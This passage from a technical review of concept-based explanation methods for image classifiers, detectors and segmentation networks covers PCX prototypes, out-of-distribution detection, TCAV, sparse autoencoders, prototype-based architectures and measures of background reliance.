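Dreyer and colleagues give several examples of correct predictions with a low likelihood. One classifier recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the fence contributed strongly to the score, and concepts for head shape contributed less than usual. Another correctly labelled a bald eagle hung as an exhibit in a room, although the usual concepts for the surroundings and the yellow beak were missing. It is reasonable to flag such predictions, since a fence shouldn't count as evidence for an ostrich, but the label may still be right.

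The opposite case, in which a prediction looks typical but relies on a spurious feature, is more dangerous. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a grey watermark that covers many of the training images. A new carton image with the same watermark would look typical. PCX compares a prediction with the network's usual behaviour, so a high likelihood shows only that the prediction fits that behaviour, which may itself be flawed. The analyst therefore has to inspect the prototypes before relying on the score.

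The same class contained a group of images of cats sitting in cartons, for which the classifier used cat features as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to the class, these predictions were clear outliers. A check of the network's confidence would have missed them, because their softmax probabilities for "carton" were high. With eight Gaussians, the cat images had their own prototype and were close to it, so whether PCX flags them as unusual depends on how many clusters the analyst chooses.

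Inspecting prototypes can also reveal mistakes in data preparation. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, represented men in uniform without a helmet. Random cropping during training had removed their heads from the images, and the classifier had learned to rely on the uniform.

### How many clusters, and how much data

Dreyer and colleagues leave the automatic choice of the number of clusters to future work. With one prototype, the class "fireboat" appeared as a boat spraying a little water, while using more prototypes separated boats with fountains from those without. Lapuschkin suggests increasing the number of clusters step by step and tracking which images move to which cluster, which gives a rough hierarchy of subclasses. However, using more clusters makes the prototypes less stable when the training images change.

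The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard statistical aid for choosing the number of clusters, rewards a good fit and penalises every extra parameter. An example from scikit-learn tries one to six clusters with four types of covariance matrix and keeps the combination with the lowest BIC. For PCX, the type of matrix matters at least as much as the number of clusters. In a layer with 512 channels, a full covariance matrix has 512 variances and 130,816 covariances. Together with the centre and the weight, each additional cluster adds 131,841 parameters. Keeping only the variances reduces this to 1,025, but the model can then no longer recognise unusual combinations such as the tyre without its hubcap.

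Few datasets have enough images to estimate the full matrix. Each cluster needs at least 513 images for the matrix to have an inverse, and many more for a reliable estimate. An ImageNet class has up to about 1,300 training images, so eight clusters would have about 160 each. CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset that Dreyer and colleagues also used, has 5,994 training images for 200 species, or about 30 per species. The vectors of 30 images vary in at most 29 of the 512 directions. In the remaining directions the estimated variance is zero, so the formula for $d^2$ would divide by zero.

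scikit-learn warns that the algorithm can then find solutions with infinite likelihood unless the user regularises the covariances, typically by adding a small constant to each variance. The constant prevents the failure but largely determines the score in those directions. With a constant of 0.000001, a deviation of just 0.01 in a direction that the training images never showed adds 100 to the squared distance. Ordinary new images will deviate in such directions too, so the analyst should set the alarm threshold with images that took no part in the fit.

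Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances become unstable with few data points. Euclidean distance to the prototype is simpler and needs no covariance matrix. In their tests on ImageNet classes, the full model outperformed k-means with Euclidean distance at detecting outliers by only two to five percentage points.

### Images from outside the training data

A classifier trained on birds will assign a species to a photograph of a kitchen. Detecting such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on it with three networks per dataset. They mixed test images with images from unrelated collections of scenes, textures or objects and measured the AUC, which is the probability, in percent, that the method scores a random unrelated image as more unusual than a random test image. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50.

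The established methods in the comparison don't use relevance. The simplest flags images with a low softmax probability. The Energy method combines all the logits into one number, which is low when no class has a high logit. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations lie from the class averages.

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
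| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX has a clear lead on CUB-200, and the Energy method is slightly ahead on the other two datasets. Much of PCX's lead comes from EfficientNet, with which the Energy method averaged 71 on CUB-200. With VGG and ResNet, the Energy method averaged 95.7, compared with 98.5 for PCX. The Euclidean version of PCX scores within a point of the full version on CUB-200, so the covariance matrices aren't the main reason for the lead. The 30 images per species are too few to determine those matrices.

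The ImageNet test was easy, as four of the five methods scored above 95. It used only the first 50 of the 1,000 classes, and the first 20 of these are all fish and birds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the Energy method on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 classes. The method's AUC was 88.7 on the same collection of textures, whereas Dreyer and colleagues report at least 99.5 for each of their networks. The networks differ, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap, but PCX probably wouldn't reach 99.1 on the full dataset.

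Foreign images that resemble the training data are harder to catch. In another test, Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to eight classes from one animal family, such as terriers, then tried to detect images from five other classes in the same family. The AUC was between 71 and 83, depending on the network. When a detector mistakes one vehicle-like object for another, the problem is closer to this test than to spotting the kitchen among the birds.

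When PCX fails to flag a foreign image as unusual, the concepts can show why. A VGG-16 classifier labelled a blurred image from a collection of scenes as a "Windsor tie", and PCX rated it as typical. Many of the training photographs for that class are low-resolution, so the classifier had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie, and one of the class's prototypes had blur among its main concepts.

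Newer work has questioned the Gaussian assumption and tried alternatives, but hasn't settled how PCX compares. In *STOOD-X methodology*, Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025) classify PCX as parametric, meaning that it assumes the data has a particular shape, and object that such assumptions may not hold in practice. Their own method applies a rank-based statistical test to the distances between a new image and its nearest neighbours in the training set, which doesn't require any particular shape. The objection is weaker against PCX than against methods with one Gaussian per class, because several Gaussians together can approximate irregularly shaped data, though each of them needs enough data.

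The closest relative of PCX is the method of Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*. It also computes relevance with LRP and measures the distance to class averages, after reducing the vectors to their main directions of variation. This avoids estimating a large covariance matrix. To the distance it adds the relevance that the bias terms absorb:

$$S(x) = \min_c \lVert \hat r(x) - \mu_c \rVert + \lambda\,|r_\beta(x)|$$

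where $\hat r(x)$ is the reduced relevance vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, $r_\beta$ the relevance of the biases and $\lambda$ a factor that puts both terms on the same scale. Chhetri and colleagues observed that the bias term separates familiar from foreign images well. PCX can't use this signal, because its vectors contain only the channels. The final version of the score also multiplies $S$ by the summed activation of the least relevant units.

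They trained classifiers on endoscopy images of healthy tissue and tried to flag images of diseases and treatments. Against ten other methods, the results were mixed:

| Dataset and network | AUC of NERO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| GastroVision, ResNet-18 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| GastroVision, DeiT | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Many errors remain even at 82.0. When the threshold limited either false alarms or misses to 5%, the other error still occurred in 77% of cases.

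Karmacharya and colleagues replace channels with features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activations using a few active features at a time. They compare a new image with the average for its predicted class in several layers and combine the results. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, the average AUC was 92.4 for a vision transformer, three points above the best competing method, and 89.6 for a ResNet-50, where the lead was only 0.3 points. Earlier layers were best at separating out textures and artificially corrupted photographs, while the final layer was best for some unfamiliar objects. The choice of layer therefore matters for PCX, which looks at one layer at a time.

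Neither NERO nor the autoencoder study includes PCX in its comparison. All these tests also evaluate classifiers on whole images, so they don't show how often PCX would catch a wrong bounding box.

### Cars and floods in the Ahr valley

Heydari and colleagues describe their study of March 2026 as the first to apply PCX to detection and segmentation. They used drone images of a flood in the Ahr valley in Germany and trained two networks:

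| | Flood segmentation | Car and person detection |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PIDNet-small | YOLOv6s6, pre-trained on other drone images |
| Training images | 1,321 | 435 |
| Validation images | 244 | 179 |
| Accuracy | Mean IoU 0.833, pixel accuracy 0.91 | F1 0.428, mean average precision 0.255 |
| Accuracy for cars alone | – | F1 0.571, average precision 0.425 |

The segmentation network is good, but the detector is weak. F1 combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. If the two shares were equal, an F1 of 0.571 would mean that 43% of the car boxes were wrong. Heydari and colleagues limited their analysis of the detector to cars because it was more accurate on them.

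They fitted four clusters to the car detections in the training images. The prototypes were white passenger cars, dark passenger cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars. The most relevant concepts for the first three were vehicle parts of the matching colour. They conclude that the detector developed four strategies for finding cars, although it was trained with all cars as one class.

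The choice of layer weakens this conclusion. The vectors come from the 3 × 3 convolution in the detector's stem that takes the image as input. Each unit there covers nine pixels, enough to detect a colour or an edge but not a car part, so clusters of these vectors are likely to differ in colour whatever strategies the later layers use. The colour groups may still reflect those strategies, because relevance passes back through the later layers before it reaches the stem, and Dreyer and colleagues found separate prototypes for brown, white and black hens even in the last block of a classifier. The analyst could check this by repeating the clustering in a late layer to see whether white and dark cars still separate, or whether cars group by size or viewing angle instead.

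The stem also gives a reason to be cautious about the names of concepts. Heydari and colleagues name one channel "white vehicle side windows" based on the images in which it was most relevant, but no unit can recognise a side window from nine pixels. More plausibly, the channel responds to a contrast between light and dark, which the later layers use when it occurs at the windows of white cars.

The blurry cars make up 11% of the training examples, and the cosine similarity between their prototype and the average car is −0.98. Heydari and colleagues explain that this cluster under-uses the usual concepts, and they see a data quality problem. But under-use alone can't produce a negative similarity. If a blurry car used every concept half as much as usual, its vector would point in the same direction and the similarity would be 1. If it used entirely different concepts, the similarity would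 be about 0. A value near −1 means that concepts with positive relevance for the average car have negative relevance for the blurry cars, in nearly the same proportions.

Under some LRP rules, a negative starting logit has this effect, and a box with a probability below 0.5 has a negative logit. Blurry cars probably get low scores, so the fourth cluster may simply contain the uncertain detections. In that case the detector would use the same features for blurry cars as for sharp ones, but find less of them. Heydari and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but comparing the logits of the four clusters would test it. They suggest warning the user whenever a new detection falls into the blurry cluster. This would still be sensible if the cluster reflects low confidence, although the detector's own score could then trigger the same warning.

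For the flood masks, Heydari and colleagues used ten clusters and PIDNet's second-to-last convolutional layer. Three prototypes showed long, narrow floods, one showed a wide flooded plain, and one showed small-scale flooding in streets. Two others were less similar to the average flood and probably represent atypical cases. The main concepts were colours of water and floods near vegetation, roads or houses, but the paper does not picture these concepts.

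A concept relevance vector contains no positions, so the clustering can't have used the outline of a flood directly. Narrow floods may have grouped together because rivers have banks and trees beside them. The contrast between the wide plain and the streets could also come from mask size, since Heydari and colleagues don't mention normalising the vectors. They also don't explain why they chose four clusters for cars and ten for floods. Ten clusters leave an average of about 132 training images each, while a full covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries even for 128 channels.

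One outlier is the roof window that the detector mistook for a white car. The detector over-used its "side windows" channel, which plausibly explains the mistake, since a pale frame around dark glass looks much like part of a white car.

To judge how well the warning works in general, an analyst needs to know what share of wrong boxes and what share of correct boxes PCX flags. Suppose it flags half of the wrong boxes and 5% of the correct ones. If 400 of 1,000 boxes are wrong, it flags 230 boxes, of which 87% are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 59, of which 17% are wrong. Heydari and colleagues give no threshold for flagging a box, but they could have measured both rates, because the 179 validation images have labels and a detector with this F1 makes plenty of mistakes. Another useful test would be whether PCX catches errors that the detector's confidence score doesn't reveal. PCX can't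 flag cars that the detector missed, because without a box there is no vector to compare.

Heydari and colleagues also claim that their framework keeps "near real-time inference capabilities" and suits drones with limited computing power, but the paper contains no timings for either the detector alone or the explanations. Comparing a vector with four prototypes takes almost no time, and the clustering happens in advance. LRP is the slow part. For an image with 30 cars, it needs 30 backward passes after a single forward pass, plus further passes for any concept heatmaps. Using the stem makes these passes as slow as possible, because relevance has to travel through almost the entire network to reach it. Using a late layer would be faster, and so would checking only the boxes that matter most to the rescuers.

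## Other sources of concepts and prototypes

CRP and PCX use the network's existing channels as concepts, so the analyst needs no concept labels and no retraining. But the analyst then has to work out what each channel represents, and some channels represent several things. Alternatively, the analyst can define concepts in advance with labelled examples, compute new features from the activations, or train a different network whose parts are designed to be interpretable.

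### Concepts defined by labelled examples

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, starts from a concept that the analyst chooses, rather than searching the channels for one that responds to it. To test whether a pedestrian detector represents heads, for example, a safety engineer collects images with and without heads, runs them through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector (CAV). To estimate how the concept affects a prediction, TCAV takes the dot product of this vector and the gradient of the class score at that layer. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly along the vector would raise the score.

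A vector trained on whole images doesn't locate the head. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), Net2Vec produces a rough mask of the concept by applying a linear classifier at every position of the feature map, which is the same as a 1 × 1 convolution. Net2Vec needs masks as training labels, and these take longer to make than yes-or-no labels. Schwalbe and Schels later enlarged the classifier's window beyond one cell to give it more context, and trained it to predict the concept's centre point.

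*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) adapts TCAV to the detectors YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD. The concept vector is trained as before, but the gradient starts from the class score of one box, so each detection gets its own result. If the detector missed an object, the user draws the box that should have been there, and the method explains the unfiltered candidate box that overlaps it most.

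To reduce labelling, they used an algorithm to propose image patches from large boxes around people in MS COCO. They looked through 30 proposed concepts and kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso". For each concept, they saved 100 patches and pasted them onto random noise to make training images.

### How stable a concept vector is

The classifier's weights depend on its training images and its random starting point. If two runs give vectors that point in different directions, they may also give different explanations of the same detection. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore trained each vector 15 times and measured

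$$S = \overline{F_1} \times \overline{\cos}$$

The first factor is the classifiers' average F1 score for recognising the concept in new images. The second is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. Both are needed because a classifier can learn the same useless vector in every run.

They compared vectors of three sizes. One has a weight for each channel and uses activations averaged over all positions. Another has a weight for each position and averages over the channels. The largest has a weight for every position in every channel. The table gives the results for SSD in the sixth of ten layers, with the first layer for comparison:

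| Weights for | Similarity between runs | F1 | Stability | Stability in first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.647 |
| Positions | 0.730 | 0.421 | 0.307 | 0.227 |
| Channels and positions | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.517 | 0.136 |

A similarity of 0.945 means that two runs typically differ by an angle of about 19°, while 0.580 means about 55°. The largest vector has far more weights than the 80 training images per concept can determine, so many different vectors separate the images about equally well. If the test images contained the three concepts equally often, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.5, which is higher than the F1 of the vector of positions. The information about body parts evidently lies in which channels are active. This supports using channels, or mixtures of them, as concepts.

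Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using the vector of channels by default, with at least 40 to 60 examples per concept. They also advise averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image in early layers, where gradients are less stable.

The high F1 scores come from an easy test. Each classifier only had to separate one body part from the other two, so the scores don't show that SSD can tell a head from a football. The 15 runs also retrained only the small classifier, not the detector, so they don't show whether a retrained detector would represent heads in the same layer or as clearly.

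### A concept can be readable without being used

A classifier may find heads in a layer's activations even though the detector doesn't use them. TCAV uses the gradient to check for this, but the check can fail. Suppose a layer has two channels. A head raises the first channel by 1, and bright light raises both by 1. A classifier can recognise heads perfectly in any light by subtracting the second channel from the first, which gives the concept vector (1, −1). If the class score equals the second channel, heads have no effect on it. But the score's gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with the concept vector is −1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that heads lower the score.

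Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, separate the two directions involved. The decoding direction, here (1, −1), reads off whether the concept is present. The encoding direction, here (1, 0), describes how the activations change when the concept appears. Only the encoding direction shows whether the prediction responds, and in this example it gives the correct answer of 0. The analyst can estimate it from the activations $x$ and the classifier's output $z$:

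$$\hat{s} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, z)}{\mathrm{var}(z)}$$

This takes little extra work once the classifier exists, so there is no good reason to measure influence along the classifier's weights. An intervention is still necessary, because a gradient only predicts the effect of small changes.

Labelled concepts are the better choice when the user already knows which concept to ask about. Schwalbe's example is checking a network against a rule such as "eyes usually belong to a movable object". Labelled concepts also make it easier to compare two versions of a detector, because the same head images can train a vector for each version, whereas channel 112 in one needn't correspond to channel 112 in the next. However, labelled concepts can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label, such as a watermark.

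### Concepts learned from the activations

Matrix factorisation looks for patterns of channels that often occur together. The analyst collects the activations of many image patches in a table $A$, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and approximates it as

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

where all the entries are zero or positive. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and each row of $U$ states how much of each concept a patch contains. Suppose the wheel concept is (2, 1, 0) and the road concept (0, 0, 1). A patch with activations (4, 2, 1) then contains two units of wheel and one of road. The number of concepts is much smaller than the number of channels, so there is less to inspect.

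CRAFT, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), applies this to crops from images of one class. It then keeps $W$ fixed and finds the amounts that best reproduce the activations of a new image. ICE, the algorithm Mikriukov and colleagues used to find the body parts, is also a factorisation. They adapted it to detectors by measuring how a small change to each concept affects the class score of a single box. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply an unsupervised concept method to networks of that size.

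Factorisation fits concepts to the activations, whether or not the later layers use those concepts. *FACE* (2025) warns that the results can look meaningful to people and still miss what the model relies on, so it adds to the fit a term that depends on the model's classifier. Doumanoglou and colleagues also use the later layers, by aligning activations that are ambiguous about a concept with uncertain predictions. Their directions often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from plain factorisation.

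A sparse autoencoder goes the other way and learns many more features than the layer has dimensions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained such autoencoders on vision transformers. An activation vector $x$ with 768 values becomes a list $f$ of 24,576 features, from which the autoencoder has to reconstruct $x$:

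$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Because each feature corresponds to a direction in the original layer, the analyst can switch one off and continue the forward pass. The reconstruction is never perfect, so Stevens and colleagues add the error $x - \hat{x}$ back after the change. This restores the original activations exactly when no feature is changed, so any difference in the output must come from the feature they switched off.

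They tried this on segmentation by training a linear layer on top of the transformer DINOv2 to label image patches. The layer reached a mean IoU of 35.1% on the scene dataset ADE20K. They found a feature that responded to sand in a picture of a beach and suppressed it throughout the image. The labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels stayed nearly the same. This is direct evidence that the labels depended on the feature. But they present only selected examples and an interactive demonstration, and don't measure how often suppressing a feature affects only the intended region. The linear layer is also weak and very different from a full segmentation network.

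Little other work has applied sparse autoencoders to segmentation or detection. *SPARC* (2025) computes heatmaps for individual sparse features and scores the heatmaps as object masks on MS COCO. This tests whether the features can locate objects but doesn't explain a segmentation network. *SegCompass* (2026) builds an autoencoder into a new model that segments objects after reasoning about a text instruction. The model selects sparse features and passes them to the part that draws the mask. A brief literature search found no sparse autoencoder trained on an object detector.

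Factorisation is therefore the more established option for a detector, and it is easy enough to try whenever the important channels have mixed meanings. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained for each layer, and the analyst may then have to name tens of thousands of features. That effort is easier to justify for a large transformer used in many applications than for one small detector.

### Segmentation from prototypical parts

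The remaining option is to replace the network. Several designs follow ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares image patches with learned patterns called prototypical parts and has to base its decision on how closely they match.

*ProtoSeg* (2023) applies this approach to semantic segmentation, with prototypical parts taken from the training images. A loss term encourages variety among the parts of each class, since several could otherwise represent the same pattern. The paper describes its accuracy as "comparable to the baseline approaches" but lists greater precision and newer architectures as future work, so "comparable" probably doesn't mean "equal".

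Its successor, *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (2024), ties each part to one of several scales, so small and large patterns can have separate parts. Training also arranges the parts in groups. A linear layer turns the similarities at each position into class probabilities, and the network enlarges the resulting probability map to the size of the image.

The linear layer makes the last step easy to explain. If a patch matches a wheel part with a similarity of 0.9 and a window part with 0.4, and the weights for "car" are 2 and 1.5, the parts contribute 1.8 and 0.6 to the car logit. These contributions add up to the total of 2.4, so dividing it between the parts requires no propagation rule.

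### A detection transformer with a prototype neck

A detector can't end with such a layer, because it still has to turn local evidence into boxes. Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoP-OD*, therefore put the prototypical parts in the middle of Deformable DETR, a detection transformer. Their prototype neck sits between the backbone and the transformer. At each image location, it

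1. adapts the backbone's features with two small layers,
2. computes a similarity score for each of 300 prototypical parts,
3. turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and
4. converts the shares into a compact vector for the transformer.

The transformer receives no other information about the image. A user can colour each location by its strongest part, or combine this map with the transformer's attention to see which parts the transformer attended to for a particular detection.

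To give the parts recognisable roles, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues assign each one to a class before training and add an alignment loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} -\log\Big(\varepsilon + m_s(d)^\top \sum_{p \in C(d)} m_p(p)\Big)$$

$D$ is the number of detected objects, $m_s(d)$ weights the image locations with a bell curve centred on the box of object $d$, and $m_p(p)$ is the map of part $p$. $C(d)$ contains the parts that belong to the object's class, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The loss is 0.51 if person parts make up 60% of the weighted area around a person, and 0.10 if they make up 90%.

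The bell curve extends past the object's outline, so the loss also pulls the background towards the parts of common classes. One of the person parts responded to the space between people. In a version with fewer parts, a single part covered both torsos and background.

On MS COCO, the neck lowered the mean average precision (mAP):

| Version | mAP | Parts active at each location |
|---|---|---|
| No neck or alignment loss | 40.0 | – |
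| Neck without alignment loss | 38.3 | 300 |
| Standard version | 38.0 | 300 |
| Half as many parts | 37.8 | 150 |
| Sparse shares | 36.7 | About 8 |
| Only the strongest part | 33.3 | 1 |

The standard version loses two points, or 5%. However, its softmax gives all 300 parts a share at every location, and the transformer can use shares too small to appear in the coloured map. The map is complete only if the neck passes on the strongest part alone, which lowers accuracy by 6.7 points, or a sixth. Both losses may be larger when measured against the full Deformable DETR. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues reduced it to a single feature map, instead of several at different scales, to make room for the neck, and the baseline of 40.0 is the score of this reduced network.

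### Concept bottlenecks with objects

A concept bottleneck predicts named concepts and feeds only those into a simple classifier. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) adds objects to this design by using Mask R-CNN or Segment Anything to propose boxes. A CLIP-based model then lists the concepts in the whole image and in each cropped box, and a linear layer classifies the image from the combined lists. The concepts explain the image's classification but not why Mask R-CNN drew a box.

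Adding objects helped most in a test where the classes follow logical rules, such as "pair of pets". Accuracy rose from 58.8% without objects to 68.8% with boxes from Mask R-CNN and 62.4% with those from Segment Anything. With as many active concepts, the bottleneck without objects reached only 60.0%, so the number of concepts doesn't explain the whole gain. But the test uses MS COCO images and object labels, on which Mask R-CNN was trained. The main comparison is with other concept bottlenecks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a bottleneck instead of an ordinary classifier.

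The linear layer also doesn't always show which object mattered. If the method sums the concepts of all boxes, two dogs and a cat produce one list, and the user can't trace "fur" back to a particular animal. Keeping a separate list for each box preserves the link, but was generally less accurate than taking the sum or the maximum.

This design suits a team that needs to classify whole scenes by the objects in them and can accept how CLIP represents each concept. CLIP's descriptions were sometimes noisy for small bounding boxes.

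### Build it in, or explain it afterwards?

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues object that heatmaps are often only approximations made after the fact. If a bottleneck passes only the prototypical parts to the transformer, its detections have to depend on those parts. LRP doesn't guarantee that detections depend on the channels it ranks highest, since another propagation rule may rank them differently.

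Stevens and colleagues object that such designs require retraining and can't analyse existing networks. This limitation matters most when explaining a failure, such as when the flood detector of Heydari and colleagues mistook a roof window for a car. Training a ProtoP-OD on the same drone images would produce a second detector, which might not make that mistake or might make it for a different reason.

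For a model already in use, this is a decisive reason to explain it afterwards. For a model still being designed, the bottleneck's guarantee is worth having, but it covers only which information gets through, not how the transformer combines it. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues acknowledge that everything before and after the neck stays opaque and that users have to experiment to learn how the parts behave. They leave it to future work to remove individual parts and measure how much the detector relied on them.

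The guarantee also doesn't cover what a part means. The network compares feature vectors, and two patches with similar vectors may look different to a person. A user who sees a wheel next to a matched patch may assume that the network found a wheel, even if it responded to dark curves or contrast. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses "inconsistent" prototypical parts in classifiers, meaning parts whose best-matching patches fall into two separate groups. It copies such a part and retrains both copies so that each matches one group. Polysemantic channels have the same problem, so building parts into the network doesn't avoid it.

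The matched region can also lie in the wrong place. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two bird images for which a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone responded mostly outside the bird. The paper promotes a rival method and gives few examples, but the problem has a plausible cause. Attention mixes information from the whole image into a transformer's features before they are compared with the prototypes, so the patch at a given position may not be the source of the match. Finding the source requires tracing the similarity score back through the backbone. According to *ProtoMask* (2025), Gautam and colleagues adapted LRP to do this and called the result Prototype Relevance Propagation. Explaining an interpretable network may therefore still require the methods used for black boxes.

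## Finding out whether a model relies on the background

In the horse example from Dreyer and colleagues (2022), part of the evidence came from the vertical bars of a hurdle. This suggests that the network may rely on the background, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the network would miss the horse without the hurdle. An analyst can investigate by measuring how much of each channel's relevance falls outside the object, then changing the background or switching the channel off and checking whether the prediction changes.

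### The context score

The context score is the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\,\bar m_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)}$$

Here $a^+_{(p,q,i)}$ is the positive relevance at pixel $(p,q)$ in the heatmap of channel $i$, and $\bar m$ is 1 outside the object's labelled box or mask and 0 inside it. If a channel's positive relevance sums to 6 inside the box and 2 outside, its score for that image is 2/8, or 0.25.

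The average counts every image equally, even if the channel mattered little in it. If a second image has 0.1 inside the box and 0.3 outside, its score is 0.75 and the average rises to 0.5, although only 27% of the relevance in the two images lies outside the box. Dreyer and colleagues limit this effect by using only the 15 detections in which the channels were most relevant.

The context score also doesn't show how much the channel matters to the prediction. In the earlier car example, the wheel, window and road channels had relevances of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5, of which 0.1, 0 and 0.4 fell on the road surface. Their context scores are therefore 0.04, 0 and 0.8, so the road channel has the highest context score but the lowest relevance. Multiplying each channel's score by its relevance and adding the results gives 0.5 of the 4 units, so the background supplies 12.5% of the car score.

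An analyst has to compute the score separately for each class. The YOLOv6 channel for rippled texture responds to feathers when the network detects a bird and to the surrounding water when it detects a boat. If its score were 0.1 for birds and 0.9 for boats, the average of 0.5 would not describe either class.

A loose box makes the score too low. For example, the box around a giraffe includes the grass between its legs. If 2 of the 6 units inside the box fall on that grass, a mask would count 4 of the 8 units as background and give a score of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Dreyer and colleagues used masks for the segmentation networks and boxes for the detectors, so a lower score for YOLOv6 than for DeepLabV3+ wouldn't show that YOLOv6 uses less background. Even a mask depends on what the annotators counted as part of the object, and in MS COCO the tap above a sink would count as background.

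### Comparing the score with altered backgrounds

If a channel really depends on the background, its relevance should change when the background does. Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise, grey or a random colour, either completely or blended half and half with the original. They define a channel's background sensitivity as the average of

$$\frac{|R_i - \tilde R_i|}{\max\{|R_i|,\,|\tilde R_i|\}}$$

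where $R_i$ is its relevance in the original image and $\tilde R_i$ its relevance in the altered one. A channel whose relevance falls from 8 to 6 has a sensitivity of 0.25, and so does one whose relevance rises from 6 to 8.

They computed context scores from three kinds of map and compared each with the sensitivity. Besides the channel's heatmap, they used its relevance and its activation in the layer itself, where the grid is much coarser than the image. The first four columns show correlations, and the last shows the typical (root mean square) difference between the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1:

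| Map used for the context score | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel heatmap (L-CRP) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance in the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation in the layer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Activation ranks the channels almost as well as relevance does, but it greatly overestimates how much context they use. For the giraffe-skin channel, for example, activation on neighbouring giraffes counts as background. The heatmaps clearly outperform relevance in the layer only for YOLOv5. For the UNet, even the heatmap scores account for only about 30% (0.55²) of the variation in sensitivity.

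The published version of the study has slightly different figures. In it, Dreyer and colleagues start segmentation explanations from the logits instead of from ones, and when calculating the sensitivity, they give more weight to images in which the channel was more relevant. The overall correlation is 0.69 for the heatmaps and 0.65 for activation, and the heatmap errors range from 0.16 to 0.20. They also tested Grad-CAM, and its correlation was only 0.25.

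This agreement isn't independent proof that the context scores are right, because background sensitivity is also measured through relevance. If LRP assigns relevance to the wrong channel in both the original and the altered image, the two scores can agree and both be wrong. LRP can also make an unaffected channel look sensitive. Suppose an object channel contributes all 4 units of a logit, and a new background activates another channel that contributes −2. The z+ rule, which Dreyer and colleagues used for this test, leaves out the −2 and assigns the new logit of 2 to the object channel. The object channel's relevance halves, so its sensitivity is 0.5, although its contribution hasn't changed and its context score is zero. A better test is to look at the network's output.

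### The frisbee and the surfboard

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether YOLOv6 uses channels that respond to dogs to detect frisbees. They removed the dog from a picture by in-painting, which fills the gap with plausible background, and the detector then missed the frisbee.

They also switched off the dog channels without changing the pictures. This lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The pictures without a dog are an important control, because switching off any channel might damage the network in general. Another useful control would be to switch off equally relevant channels that respond to the frisbee itself.

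A 6% drop lowers the probability of a detection with a logit of 2 only from 88% to 87%, so it would rarely cause a miss unless the detection was already close to the threshold. In-painting may have had a larger effect because it removed the whole dog, while the other test switched off only three channels in one of several parallel branches. In-painting can also alter pixels next to the frisbee, and the missed frisbee is a single example. Together, the two tests show that the dog contributes to frisbee detections, but not how often those detections depend on it.

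YOLOv6 relies more on context to detect surfboards. Switching off three channels that responded to people, out of the layer's 512, made it miss surfboards in some pictures. Dreyer and colleagues show four such cases. Switching off surfboard channels affected the detection of people less.

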